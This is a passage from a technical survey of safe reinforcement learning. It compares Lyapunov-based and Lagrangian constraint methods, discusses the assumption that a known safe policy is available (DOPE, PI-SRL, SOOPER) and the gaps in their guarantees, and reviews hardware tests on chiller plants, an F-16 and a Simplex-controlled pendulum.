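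A single large linear program gives the exact optimum for a finite problem with known probabilities, but it took over 9,500 seconds on a 60 × 60 grid. Safe value iteration took about 5,000 seconds, and safe policy iteration took roughly 1,500, with about 60 rounds of policy optimisation at 25 seconds each.

In the learning experiments, the robot did not know the probabilities and observed either its position or an image of the grid. The limit was 1 or 5. Safe DQN and safe DPI reached good rewards, in some cases close to unconstrained learners, and once they found a safe policy, their later policies stayed safe. The Lagrangian learner often got less reward and broke the limit more during training, even though its multiplier was tuned by an extensive search. But Chow and colleagues started the learners from a randomised policy to make the task harder, so these runs did not test the guarantee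 for a learner that starts from a known safe policy.

### Continuous actions

A robot arm or a car has infinitely many possible actions, so a learner cannot solve a linear program over all of them in every state. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum et al.) proposes two solutions.

The first, action projection, adds a final layer to the policy network that moves each proposed action as little as possible to satisfy a linear version of the inequality. Let a be the proposed action, b the known safe policy's action, and g the gradient of the expected future cost with respect to the action, measured at b. The layer outputs

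a − g · max(0, (g·(a − b) − ε) / (g·g)).

The paper prints a plus sign before the correction, which would push the action further over the limit. With discounting, ε is (1 − γ) times the slack, so a slack of 3 and γ = 0.99 give ε = 0.03. If b is 0, the learner proposes an action of 1, and each unit of action adds 0.1 to the expected cost, the layer reduces the action to 0.3.

This is exact only if the cost is linear in the action. If the added cost were 0.1a + 0.5a², the action 0.3 would add 0.075, two and a half times the allowance.

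The other solution, parameter projection, constrains the update of the whole network. It replaces the inequality in every state with a single inequality on the average over sampled states. Averaging over the states that the new policy visits would guarantee the limit, but the samples come from the old policy. The resulting constraint is the same as in constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method from 2017 that limits how far each update can change the policy.

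Because these approximations can produce an unsafe policy, the study adds a recovery rule. When a policy exceeds the limit, the learner ignores the reward and reduces the cost. A designer can also set a stricter limit than the real one to leave a margin.

The main experiments used four simulated tasks, each with two underlying learning algorithms and ten runs per method:

- A two-legged runner had to keep its speed below 1, with a limit of 50 on the number of violations in 200 steps.
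- A point robot earned rewards for circling but had to stay within a strip, with a limit of 7 in 65 steps.
- A point robot and a four-legged robot collected apples while avoiding bombs, with limits between 2 and 10.

The Lyapunov methods soon brought the cost below the limit, while the Lagrangian method fluctuated around it. In six of the eight comparisons, the Lagrangian method either earned clearly less reward or violated the limit during training when the Lyapunov methods did not. On the circling task, the Lagrangian method did about as well as the Lyapunov methods with one algorithm, and with the other it earned much more reward but broke the limit more often. The study used parameter projection as a stand-in for CPO, so it does not show how the original CPO would compare.

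The results were weaker in a simulated office, where a robot with noisy sensors had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles hard. Over 50 runs per method, the Lyapunov methods succeeded more often than the Lagrangian one, but every method ended above the cost limit. The study attributes the excess cost to approximation error, randomness and a limit that may have been too strict. One policy trained in simulation later drove a real Fetch robot 500 metres through an office. This tested the trained policy's behaviour but not safety during learning.

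### Limiting the probability of failure

A limit on expected cost can also be an exact limit on the probability of failure. Chow and colleagues add one bit to the state to record whether the run has already entered the unsafe set, and they assign a cost of 1 only to the first entry. The total cost is then 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost equals the probability of failure.

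*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) uses this construction to find the states from which a system can avoid failure with probability at least 1 − α. At each iteration, the learner picks the policy with the lowest estimated failure probability among those that satisfy the Lyapunov inequality; it does not maximise a reward. If the estimates are exact, every state that was safe under the old policy is also safe under the new one.

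The limit now has to hold from every state in that set, so the allowance is the smallest ratio of slack to expected remaining steps among those states. A single state with a failure probability just below α therefore brings the allowance close to zero for all of them.

A policy that minimises risk also stays away from the edge of the safe set, where the estimates most need improving. Huh and Yang therefore train a second policy that takes as much risk as the inequality allows. On a row of squares where only the left side is known to be safe, this policy would step from the last square known to be safe to the next square with probability α. If it returns safely, the safe set can expand.

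α was set to 0.2, which tolerates failure in one run out of five. The first test was a point mass controlled by its acceleration, with 20 runs per method. The exploring learner correctly identified 44% of the safe states on average, compared with 34% for an ordinary learner. The ordinary learner also stayed within the permitted failure rate, so the result is evidence that the exploring learner identifies safe states faster, but not that it learns more safely.

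On a simulated two-joint arm, with ten runs per method, the exploring learner wrongly classified 4.1% of all states as safe, and the ordinary learner 7.3%. The results varied widely between runs. This version used neural networks and replaced the inequality with a Lagrangian penalty. Huh and Yang switched the penalty off for the risk-minimising policy to save computation. They acknowledge that the guarantees cannot strictly hold when the estimates are approximate.

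### Comparisons with Lagrangian methods

Chow and colleagues compared their methods with Lagrangian ones. A later test by another group was less favourable to Chow's methods. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2021) proposed a new Lyapunov method and compared it with action projection, which the group reimplemented because they could not obtain the original code.

Their method adds a barrier to the training loss:

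−β log(ε − Δ),

where Δ is the increase in expected future cost when the learner replaces the known safe policy's action with its own. The barrier becomes infinite as Δ approaches ε. In practice, each update uses only the slope of the barrier at Δ = 0, which is β/ε times the slope of the cost. The method is therefore close to a Lagrangian one with λ = β/ε. The difference is that this multiplier rises before the policy reaches the limit. When the slack shrinks from 10 to 0.1, it increases a hundredfold. If the slack is 0, the logarithm is undefined, so the starting policy has to be strictly below the limit.

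Sikchi and colleagues tested each method on 12 tasks from OpenAI's Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals or push boxes past hazards. They set the cost limit at 25 and trained each method three times per task, for 20 million steps each time. No method learned to control the four-legged robot well, so the table covers only averages over the eight tasks with the two simpler robots. Returns are relative to those of PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the cost limit.

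| Method | Training policies above the limit | Final return relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 53% | 47% |
| CPO | 55% | 21% |
| Action projection | 49% | 30% |
| Recovery rule only | 68% | 45% |
| Lyapunov barrier | 6% | 38% |

Action projection exceeded the limit almost as often as the Lagrangian method and earned less reward. The barrier method exceeded it far less often but gave up a moderate amount of reward. Most of its violations came from one task. Even a learner trained only to reduce the cost did not find a safe policy in that task, so the barrier method's main assumption was false there.

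The "recovery rule only" learner maximises reward while its policy's cost is below the limit and minimises cost while it is above. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that this rule alone can explain how CPO and action projection perform. The averages support this only in part, because the rule alone led to more violations than either method. The constraints seem both to prevent some violations and to reduce the reward. In a smaller test, violations under CPO and action projection increased quickly as the critic received less data, while the barrier method was more robust.

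*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes Lagrangian methods as still the standard choice for model-free learners. They are simple to add to existing algorithms. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) cites a proof that, under mild conditions, the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. The weakness of Lagrangian methods is their behaviour before they converge.

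Researchers have tried to fix this by treating the adjustment of the multiplier as a control problem. One version adjusts λ with a PID controller, which responds to the size of the violation, its accumulated total and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that both the classical and PID versions still oscillate and often exceed the limit. The paper's controller, which estimates disturbances and compensates for them, reduced violations by up to 74%.

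The two approaches are also merging. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* penalises violations of a learned descent condition during training, as a Lagrangian method would, and then corrects each action with a projection when the policy runs. The comparisons by Chow and colleagues and by Sikchi and colleagues predate the newest multiplier controllers, so they cannot show whether a Lyapunov constraint still has an advantage over a well-controlled penalty.

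## The assumption that a safe policy is already known

Nearly all the guarantees described so far start from a policy already known to be safe. A learner needs such a policy, but the policy is not enough by itself.

Suppose a learner must choose between two actions, A and B, and has tried neither. In one possible world only A is fatal, and in another only B is. The learner has to choose before it has any evidence about which world it is in, so it chooses A with the same probability p in both. It then dies with probability p in the first world and 1 − p in the second. These add up to 1, so whatever algorithm the learner uses, its probability of dying is at least ½ in one of the two worlds.

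Suppose there is also a third action, C, which is harmless in both worlds and always has the same result. The learner can survive by choosing C forever, but it learns nothing about A and B by doing so. Let q be the probability that it ever tries A or B. Until then, its experience is the same in both worlds, so in one of them it dies with probability at least q/2. To keep the risk below 5% in both worlds, it must choose C forever in more than 90% of runs, no matter how much better than C the harmless one of A and B is.

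The learner therefore needs a way to infer the results of untried actions from the results of C. A model allows this if C's results depend on the same unknown quantity as A's. In the running example, readings at 0.55 revealed what would happen at 0.67. Smoothness allows it if A is only slightly different from C. Slack in the safety limit instead lets the learner try A without knowing anything about it. If the limit is an average of 0.05 failures per run, the learner may try A in 5% of runs. This is useful when a failure can be repaired, but not when the first failure destroys the machine.

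*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) makes the same point about a very simple control problem, in which the next state is ax + bu plus noise. If a and b could be any numbers, no first action u is safe for all of them. The paper therefore assumes some initial information that, apart from small terms, amounts to being able to identify one safe controller.

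### How much safety the known policy must have

The strongest version of the assumption is that the known policy works from every state. The fallback can then recover from any action the learner takes, so no action is fatal and the two-worlds problem does not arise. CALF-Wrapper needs such a policy.

Simplex controllers only need a policy that is safe from a known region, such as the recoverable region. Methods that certify a region while learning start from a small safe set around the target. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) infers the region from demonstrations.

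A policy can also be safe only on average, and only from the starting state. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) assumes a policy whose expected cost is a known amount below the limit. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) makes a similar assumption for a learner that explores before anyone has chosen its reward. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of policies that meet the limit. A policy that is safe only in this sense may be useless in states it would never reach by itself.

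*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the known policy is safe with high probability. The designer specifies a range of plausible dynamics, and the policy must meet the cost limit for all of them. The weakest version of the assumption is that the policy is safe in a simulator, with no bound on the simulator's error.

| Known in advance | Methods | What carries knowledge to untried actions |
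|---|---|---|
| A policy that works from every state | CALF, Multi-CALF and CALF-Wrapper; Perkins and Barto's descending controllers; Chekan and colleagues' fallback for each mode | Known dynamics or an initial model; CALF needs neither, because its fallback can recover from anywhere |
| A policy that is safe from a known region | Simplex designs (Phan, Mehmood and Jäger, with their colleagues); shielding (Bastani, Banerjee and colleagues, Goodall); Tsai and colleagues' quadcopter controllers; Berkenkamp and colleagues' growing region; García and Fernández | A one-step prediction, a simulator, a Gaussian process or smoothness |
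| A policy with an expected cost below the limit | Chow and colleagues; Huh and Yang; Sikchi and colleagues; SAILR; Bura and colleagues; Huang and colleagues; As and colleagues | Slack, together with learned estimates or smoothness |
| A policy that is safe with high probability | Wendl and colleagues | A model with error bounds, and slack |
| A policy that is safe in a simulator | Neural controllers verified on a model (Shi, Li, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli); the first path-tracking controller by Jäger and colleagues | The simulator |
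| No safe policy | Recovery RL; Lagrangian methods; Gill and Constantiescu; Han and colleagues | Recorded violations, or trial and error |

ActSafe relies on both smoothness and slack to expand its set of safe policies. A new policy joins the set if some policy already in it satisfies P + D ≤ d, where d is the cost limit. P is the old policy's expected cost under the worst plausible dynamics, and D bounds how much the cost could rise when the new policy replaces it. D grows with the difference between the two policies' actions. If P equals d, D has to be zero and the set cannot grow.

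Policy updates can be tiny even with slack. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps, each step's cost is at most 1, the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics are both 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. With a slack of 5, the new policy's actions may differ from the old one's by only about 0.00005 at each step. For larger problems, As and colleagues use a separate, practical variant.

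### DOPE and the price of a small margin

DOPE handles problems with finitely many states and actions and with runs of H steps. The learner does not know the transition probabilities or the costs. It does know a safe policy and that policy's exact expected cost C_b, which is below the limit C. In each run it proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates from past counts what each action costs and where it leads, with confidence intervals.
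2. It raises the estimated cost of each action by a penalty, which shrinks as it tries the action more often.
3. It adds a bonus for the same rarely tried actions to its objective and assumes the most favourable transition probabilities within the intervals.
4. It runs the policy with the best objective among those whose penalised cost is at most C.

The penalty is large enough to cover both the errors in the cost estimates and the favourable assumption in step 3, so with high probability every policy that DOPE runs meets the limit.

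DOPE assumes no smoothness, so an untried action remains completely unknown, and the risk of first trying it has to fit within the slack. Bura and colleagues' smallest test has three states, two actions, six steps per run and a slack of 2.4. For 100,000 runs and δ = 0.05, their formula gives an untried action a penalty of nearly 1,600, so a policy can try it with a probability of at most about 0.15%.

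At first the penalties are so large that even the known safe policy fails the test in step 4. DOPE therefore runs that policy for the first K₀ runs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with S states and A actions,

K₀ = S²AH⁴ / (C − C_b)².

Over K runs, the regret compared with the best safe policy is at most about

SH³√(AK) / (C − C_b).

Halving the slack thus quadruples the waiting time and doubles the bound on regret. In the small test, where C is 3 and C_b is 0.6, K₀ is 4,050 runs. If C_b were 2.7, K₀ would be 259,200.

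Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with earlier algorithms on this test and on a simulated video stream, where the learner had to keep a buffer from emptying without using a fast connection too often. Over 20 repetitions, DOPE never exceeded the cost limit. An algorithm with no penalty on uncertain costs exceeded it repeatedly. An earlier cautious algorithm stayed safe but learned much more slowly because it kept using the known safe policy for so long.

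The experiments also varied the known safe policy. Less cautious policies led to somewhat lower regret, even though they have less slack and the theorem gives them a worse bound. This is probably because a less cautious policy performs better during the waiting period. The difference was modest, so the choice of policy seems to matter less in these small problems than the formulas suggest.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) lowers the power of H in the regret bound from 3 to 2.5. The bound still has the slack in its denominator, and the algorithm still starts by running a known safe policy.

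### PI-SRL, which learns around a predefined policy

García and Fernández's algorithm, PI-SRL, relies on three assumptions about its predefined policy. The first is that the policy can demonstrate the task safely. The second is that, in unfamiliar states, its actions make accidents less likely and lead back to familiar states. The third is that it is far from optimal, since otherwise there would be little to learn.

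The learner first copies the predefined policy by storing pairs of states and actions. It treats a state as known if it lies within a distance θ of a stored state. In a known state, it repeats the action stored with the nearest state. In an unknown state, the predefined policy chooses the action and the learner stores the new pair. In a simulated parking task, the learner took nearly all its actions from memory after 40 to 50 trials, and the car did not hit anything during this copying stage.

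The learner then tries to improve by adding random noise to its stored actions. It keeps a changed action if the result was better than expected and the run's total reward was within 5% of the best so far. The predefined policy still takes over in unknown states.

García and Fernández rely on two smoothness assumptions, that nearby states have similar best actions and that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. Both assumptions fail at the edge of a cliff. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance the system moves in one step under the predefined policy, which need not be related to how close the danger is.

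The amount of noise is the risk parameter. García and Fernández start with a standard deviation of 9 × 10⁻⁷ and raise it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes high. A designer who follows this procedure may learn that the noise is too large only from the accidents it causes. García and Fernández acknowledge that PI-SRL is completely safe only if it stops after copying.

### Where safe policies come from

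Huang and colleagues call the assumption that a safe policy is already known "reasonable in practice", because many engineering systems already run on solutions that people have checked, such as rules for driving or expert settings for mobile phone networks. Where no such solution exists, they suggest imitating expert demonstrations or using policy gradients to reduce the cost until it is below the limit.

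This is convincing for a system with a long operating record. But their theorem requires a known margin κ between the policy's expected cost and the limit, and an absence of accidents alone doesn't establish one. On their scale, where each run's cost is between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 15,000 runs are enough to establish with 95% confidence that the expected cost is at most 0.01 above the measured average. That many runs are available for a phone network but not for a new robot.

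The margin κ also limits how much the learner can explore. Huang and colleagues' method takes a random action with probability ε at each of t chosen steps of a run, and εt must be less than κ. With κ = 0.01 and two such steps, ε must be below 0.5%. They prove that safe exploration nonetheless needs no more data than unrestricted exploration, up to constant factors.

Policy gradients can reduce the cost only by trial and error. On the real machine, the early policies would exceed the limit, which is what the safe policy was supposed to prevent. This suggestion therefore works only in a simulator or where violations do little harm.

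When engineers have a good model, they can use classical control to design a policy that is safe near the target. But simulations can overestimate the region from which that policy works, as they did in the path-tracking experiments.

A human operator can also act as the fallback. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a person watches a program learn Atari games and replaces actions that would lead to a catastrophe. In one test, the catastrophe was moving the paddle in Pong too close to the bottom of the screen. The overseer could prevent this at the last moment by moving the paddle up, which took no skill at the game. The overseer could not always prevent the loss of a point this way, because the decisive mistake often came hundreds of frames earlier. An overseer who steps in only when danger is visible can therefore prevent only the catastrophes that are still avoidable at that point.

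Demonstrations from a safe controller do not necessarily yield a safe policy. García and Fernández recorded 100 runs of a working controller for a simulated helicopter, which gave 600,000 state-action pairs. A policy that copied the action from the nearest recorded state kept crashing the helicopter. Small copying errors added up and took the helicopter to states missing from the data, where the copied action could be badly wrong. PI-SRL avoids this by using the original controller in unknown states, so that controller has to remain available.

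### Safe Exploration via Policy Priors

Wendl and colleagues call their algorithm SOOPER and their known safe policy the prior policy. They obtain this policy from an imperfect simulator or recorded data, and make it cautious enough to allow for errors in either.

#### Training the prior policy

For most of the simulated tests, they randomly vary the simulator's physical properties, such as pole length, friction or motor strength. During training, they add a cost wherever these versions of the simulator predict different next states, so the policy learns to avoid situations where the simulator is unreliable. With recorded data, they instead learn a model of the dynamics and penalise actions for which the model's predictions are uncertain.

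The theory assumes that the prior policy meets the cost limit under all dynamics in the plausible range. It also assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prior's expected future cost is no higher than the optimal policy's from any state. This second condition is hard to meet because a policy that drives slowly and avoids obstacles may be very safe from the starting state, yet handle a skid worse than the optimal policy would.

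#### When the prior takes over

At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a cautious estimate of the future cost if the learner takes its proposed action and the prior policy acts from then on. The learner takes the action if the sum is below the limit d. Otherwise the prior policy acts instead and, under the proof's assumptions, keeps acting for the rest of the run. If the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4, an action with an estimated future cost of 5 is acceptable, but one with an estimate of 6.5 is not.

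The estimate comes from a critic trained on the learned model. At every step, the critic adds λ times the model's uncertainty to the cost, which avoids a search for the worst plausible dynamics. The theoretical λ is about 5,900 for a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, confidence intervals of two standard deviations, a noise level of 0.1 and costs of at most 1. An uncertainty of 0.001 at each step would then add about 590 to the estimate, although the true discounted cost cannot exceed 100. In experiments by Wendl and colleagues on a cart that swings up a pole, larger values of λ made the learner keep to the limit more consistently, with little loss of performance.

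#### Learning to outperform the prior

The learned policy trains inside the learned model, where unsafe actions do no harm. A simulated run ends when the prior would have taken over, and the learner receives a conservative estimate of the reward the prior would have collected from there. The learner therefore benefits from avoiding a takeover only if it can safely collect more reward than the prior. SAILR instead gives a fixed penalty for each takeover.

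The learner receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Data from those states make the cost estimate less cautious, so the test accepts more actions. ActSafe first explores without regard to reward, then pursues reward. SOOPER does both at once, which allows Wendl and colleagues to bound the total regret over N runs, including the early ones. The bound is proportional to Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics.

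For very smooth kernels, Γ grows roughly logarithmically, and the average regret per run tends to zero. The bound can be uninformative for rougher kernels. With the widely used Matérn-5/2 kernel and three inputs, Γ grows roughly as N^0.375, so the bound grows as N^1.8, which is faster than the linear regret of a learner that never improves.

#### A gap in the safety proof

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is at most d in every episode. The proof is by induction. If an action passes the test, the prior can take over at the next step and keep the expected total below d.

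This is sound when the same action always has the same result, but it fails when results are random. Leaving discounting aside, suppose a crash costs 1, the limit is 0.05 and the prior never crashes. In each run, the learner comes to ten shortcuts, each with a 4% chance of a crash. Until it crashes, its cost so far is 0 and the estimate for the next shortcut is 0.04, so the test accepts each one. The probability of a crash during the run is then about 34%, nearly seven times the limit.

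The test counts only costs that have occurred and leaves out risks that the learner took without harm. The step of the proof that covers a takeover averages over every state that might have followed the last accepted action. But the prior takes over mainly after bad outcomes, while after good ones the learner goes on to take further risks. Subtracting each risk from the budget when it is accepted would repair the proof. In the example, this would allow only one shortcut. Goodall's allowances, which add up to the total permitted risk, work this way.

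#### Results

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the real dynamics differed from those used to train the prior. They compared it with SAILR and with two standard methods for constrained problems, all starting from the same prior. They ran each method five times and usually measured its average cost over 128 runs. Only SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on every task. Where other methods also stayed within the limit, SOOPER's reward was at least as high as theirs.

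It also stayed within the limit when it learned to swing up a pole from camera images and when its prior came from 2 million recorded steps of a navigation task. Three priors with different degrees of caution all led to good final policies on a harder navigation task.

The prior policy helped with learning as well as safety. In one test, it came from a navigation task with a goal twice as wide as the one the learner had to reach. Learners that started from this policy succeeded, but one that used it only as a fallback and started its own policy from scratch had not learned the task after 200 episodes. A hand-written fallback that only braked kept the robot within the limit, but learning was slower.

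The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that has to reach a goal behind three tyres, with the policy choosing an action 60 times a second. The prior came from a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, the final policy earned about twice the prior's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. In a second test, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, with similar success. They collected these steps by running the policy from the simulator, so the second prior also depended on an earlier safe policy.

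The cost of hitting a tyre depends on the car's kinetic energy, so the car can touch a tyre gently and still stay within the limit. The results are good evidence that SOOPER can improve a cautious policy without many high-cost failures. They are also the main evidence that it is safe when outcomes are random, because of the gap in the proof.

### When the policy is unsafe or the machine changes

If the supposedly safe policy exceeds the limit, DOPE exceeds it in all K₀ runs of the initial waiting period, which lasts thousands of runs even in the small test. A designer could monitor the cost during this period and stop early, but the algorithm does not do this itself.

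SOOPER can get stuck on its prior policy. If the estimated cost of every available action is above the limit at the start of a run, the test rejects them all and the prior policy acts instead, and the same happens in the next run. If the prior is safe and the estimate is only too high, data from these runs may eventually correct it. If the prior is unsafe, the system keeps running a policy that breaks the limit, because SOOPER has no other fallback.

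Changes in the machine cause a different problem, because DOPE gives old and new data equal weight. Suppose an action has cost 0.1 on average over 10,000 attempts and, after a part wears out, costs 0.5. After 100 more attempts, the estimate is only 0.104. With the settings of the small test, the confidence interval for the cost extends only to about 0.17, so DOPE would greatly underestimate the action's cost.

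The theoretical version of SOOPER keeps only dynamics that have been plausible in every episode so far. This set can shrink but never grow, so once the data have ruled out the behaviour of a worn tyre, that behaviour cannot be added back.

Wendl and colleagues did test one kind of mismatch by adding random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. The priors had trained without such errors. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks, which they attribute to sufficiently cautious priors. A weakening brake is a harder case because its error is always in one direction and grows over time, whereas these errors averaged out to zero and were present from the first episode.

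### Learning without a known safe policy

Some methods replace the safe policy with other prior knowledge. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) starts from a prior belief, a probability distribution over possible models of the environment. The learner may explore only if, under this belief, it will probably be able to return. Enforcing this requirement exactly is NP-hard, so the paper replaces the possible models with a single average model and corrects its rewards so that the average model never overstates safety. The learner stays safe according to its belief but may be more cautious than necessary.

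*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a learner with a completely uninformative prior cannot tell safe actions from unsafe ones, which brings back the two-worlds problem. The paper tested three priors on a task in which a learner crosses a slippery bridge. With the least informative prior, the learner crossed fewer than 30 times. With a more informative one, it crossed about 385 times and entered unsafe states 0.5 times per experiment on average. With the most informative prior, it crossed about 407 times but entered unsafe states 14.4 times, so a more informative prior did not always make the learner safer.

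*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests a policy against every sampled version of the dynamics, so the designer's initial knowledge must be precise enough for a single policy to be safe under all of them. Computing such a policy is easier than building it by hand, but the prior must already exclude the worst possibilities.

#### Asking for help

A learner can also ask a mentor for help. In the two-worlds problem, a mentor who can recognise the fatal action resolves the dilemma with one answer. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies a learner that has no prior knowledge, can never start over and never observes how dangerous its own actions were. In general, such a learner must either ask for help in a fixed share of all rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

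But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and its answers also apply in similar situations, both the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help and the total probability of a catastrophe tend to zero. Earlier results implied this only for the average risk per round, which is much weaker, because a 1% risk per round makes a catastrophe practically certain over 10,000 rounds.

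*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the idea to learners whose actions change later states. It measures similarity as a distance between states, and knowledge becomes less reliable as the distance grows. PI-SRL similarly uses its predefined policy when no stored state is close enough.

A mentor is a known safe policy that answers on request, so these methods keep the assumption in a weaker form. The mentor does not have to be a program, and nobody has to calculate its cost or its region. But it must answer before the learner acts, and at 60 decisions a second, as on the race car, a person would have about 17 milliseconds to answer.

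#### Accepting some violations

*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) assumes no prior knowledge. The learner treats every state as safe until it has visited an unsafe one. From its experience, the method builds a simplified map that encloses the known unsafe states in boxes. If the map shows too high a probability of failure, the method turns a small part of it where failures happen into a simulation. The learner trains in the simulation, with a penalty for reaching an unsafe box, before it returns to the real environment.

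This reduced safety violations by 40.3% on average compared with standard algorithms, and by 29.1% compared with earlier methods of the same kind, with similar rewards. The method can prevent repeated mistakes, but the learner still has to encounter each kind of danger once.

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) aim for zero cost at the end of training. Each update needs to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible with a small change to the policy, which leaves room to improve the reward. They prove that an idealised version converges to zero cost in finite problems and to the highest reward among zero-cost policies. The policies used during training may still cause harm.

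A learner can also break the limits for a while to find its own safe policy. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of its algorithm that spends a fixed number of episodes trying out policies. From these episodes it calculates a cautious estimate of the slack, including a correction for chance that roughly halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The main algorithm then starts with a known safe policy that picks one of the trial policies at random for each run. This mixture can meet the limits on average even if some of the policies in it do not.

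## Tests on hardware, in deployed systems and against other methods

Evidence from real machines is much scarcer than evidence from simulators. Apart from the race car and the path-tracking robot, the hardware evidence comes mainly from two chiller plants, a fighter jet, a laboratory pendulum and a rover that drives along corridors. All of these had a conventional fallback controller, but the chiller plants were the only ones where engineers ran the fallback alone for long enough to measure what learning had added.

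### Cooling two sites

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a learned controller on the chiller plants of a university and of a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller read 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates, and chose 12 settings. The fallback was each plant's usual rule-based controller, supplied by the building-management company Trane.

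At each step, the system generated up to 100,000 candidate actions. An ensemble of ten neural networks predicted how much energy each would use and how it would affect 24 constrained quantities over the next 15 minutes. The system discarded an action if the average prediction plus one standard deviation exceeded a limit. If the errors were Gaussian with that standard deviation, an action that only just passed this test would break the limit 16% of the time.

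The fallback took over if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance, if no candidate action passed the tests, or if an engineer intervened. A person then had to switch the learned controller back on. The fallback could therefore act after a violation, whereas a rule based on a recoverable region has to act before one. Acting late is tolerable in a building because slightly warm water does no lasting damage.

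The learned controller and the fallback ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It met the limits about as often as the fallback, which also broke some of them because engineers had set them too tightly. Luo and colleagues do not report how often the fallback had to take over.

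This is the best evidence that a learned controller can outperform its fallback on real equipment. However, some of the saving may not come from learning, because a hand-written rule decided how many chillers to run and Luo and colleagues could not test the parts of the system separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It does not count the cooling of Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one used there, but they report no data-centre results.

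### Flight tests

The most demanding hardware test used a human pilot instead of a learned policy. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe five flights of a modified F-16 in which the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and load factor (the acceleration the pilot feels, in multiples of gravity). Their model of the jet has eight state variables. The fallback is a level 180-degree turn, which they designed and tuned using simulations and pilots' comments.

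As in Bastani's shield, a simulation runs the fallback from the current state. The smallest margin to any limit in that simulation is h. The system then mixes the two commands, with a weight of e^(−βh) on the fallback's and the rest on the pilot's. With β = 1, the fallback's weight is 5% at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1 and 100% at zero. Unlike Ramakrishna and colleagues' mixture, this one has a safety proof, because the fallback acts alone at the edge of the recoverable region, and in continuous time the state cannot leave the region without crossing that edge.

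The system completed all 14 test points and kept the jet within its altitude and position limits. The measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because Singletary and colleagues had limited only the commanded load factor, and the actuators overshot it. Near the altitude limits, the jet bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the fallback controller.

First-hand reports on learned flight controllers provide less evidence. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a monitor that corrected a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the aircraft was simulated. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) outlines a demonstration with a test aircraft and an intruder. A neural network and a backup planner each proposed an avoidance route, and a monitor chose between them.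 The scenarios included a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. Cofer's slides don't report how many encounters, interventions or violations occurred.

Automatic systems on F-16s override the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground or another F-16. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that these systems contain no machine learning, so their record supports run-time monitors in general but not using them to supervise learned policies.

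### A pendulum and a rover under Simplex

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes building Simplex controllers for two machines that use neural networks. In both, the network runs in one isolated partition of the computer, and the monitor and fallback run in another. A software fault or cyberattack in the network's partition should therefore leave the safety functions intact.

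The first machine is a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. Its state consists of two angles and two speeds. An evolutionary algorithm trained the network in simulation to keep the pole upright. The group designed a linear fallback controller, whose estimated region of attraction is the ellipsoid xᵀPx < 1. This controller takes over when the state leaves the ellipsoid, and the network resumes control when xᵀPx falls below 0.1.

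Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting the state one step ahead. They left out this prediction because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid seemed much smaller than the true region. When they varied the model's parameters by 5% in simulation, the fallback recovered from every state they sampled on the ellipsoid's boundary.

In the run the researchers present, a push destabilises the pole, the fallback controller stabilises it again, and the neural network resumes control. They don't report the number of trials or how the fallback performs on its own. They also note that balancing a pendulum does not require a neural network.

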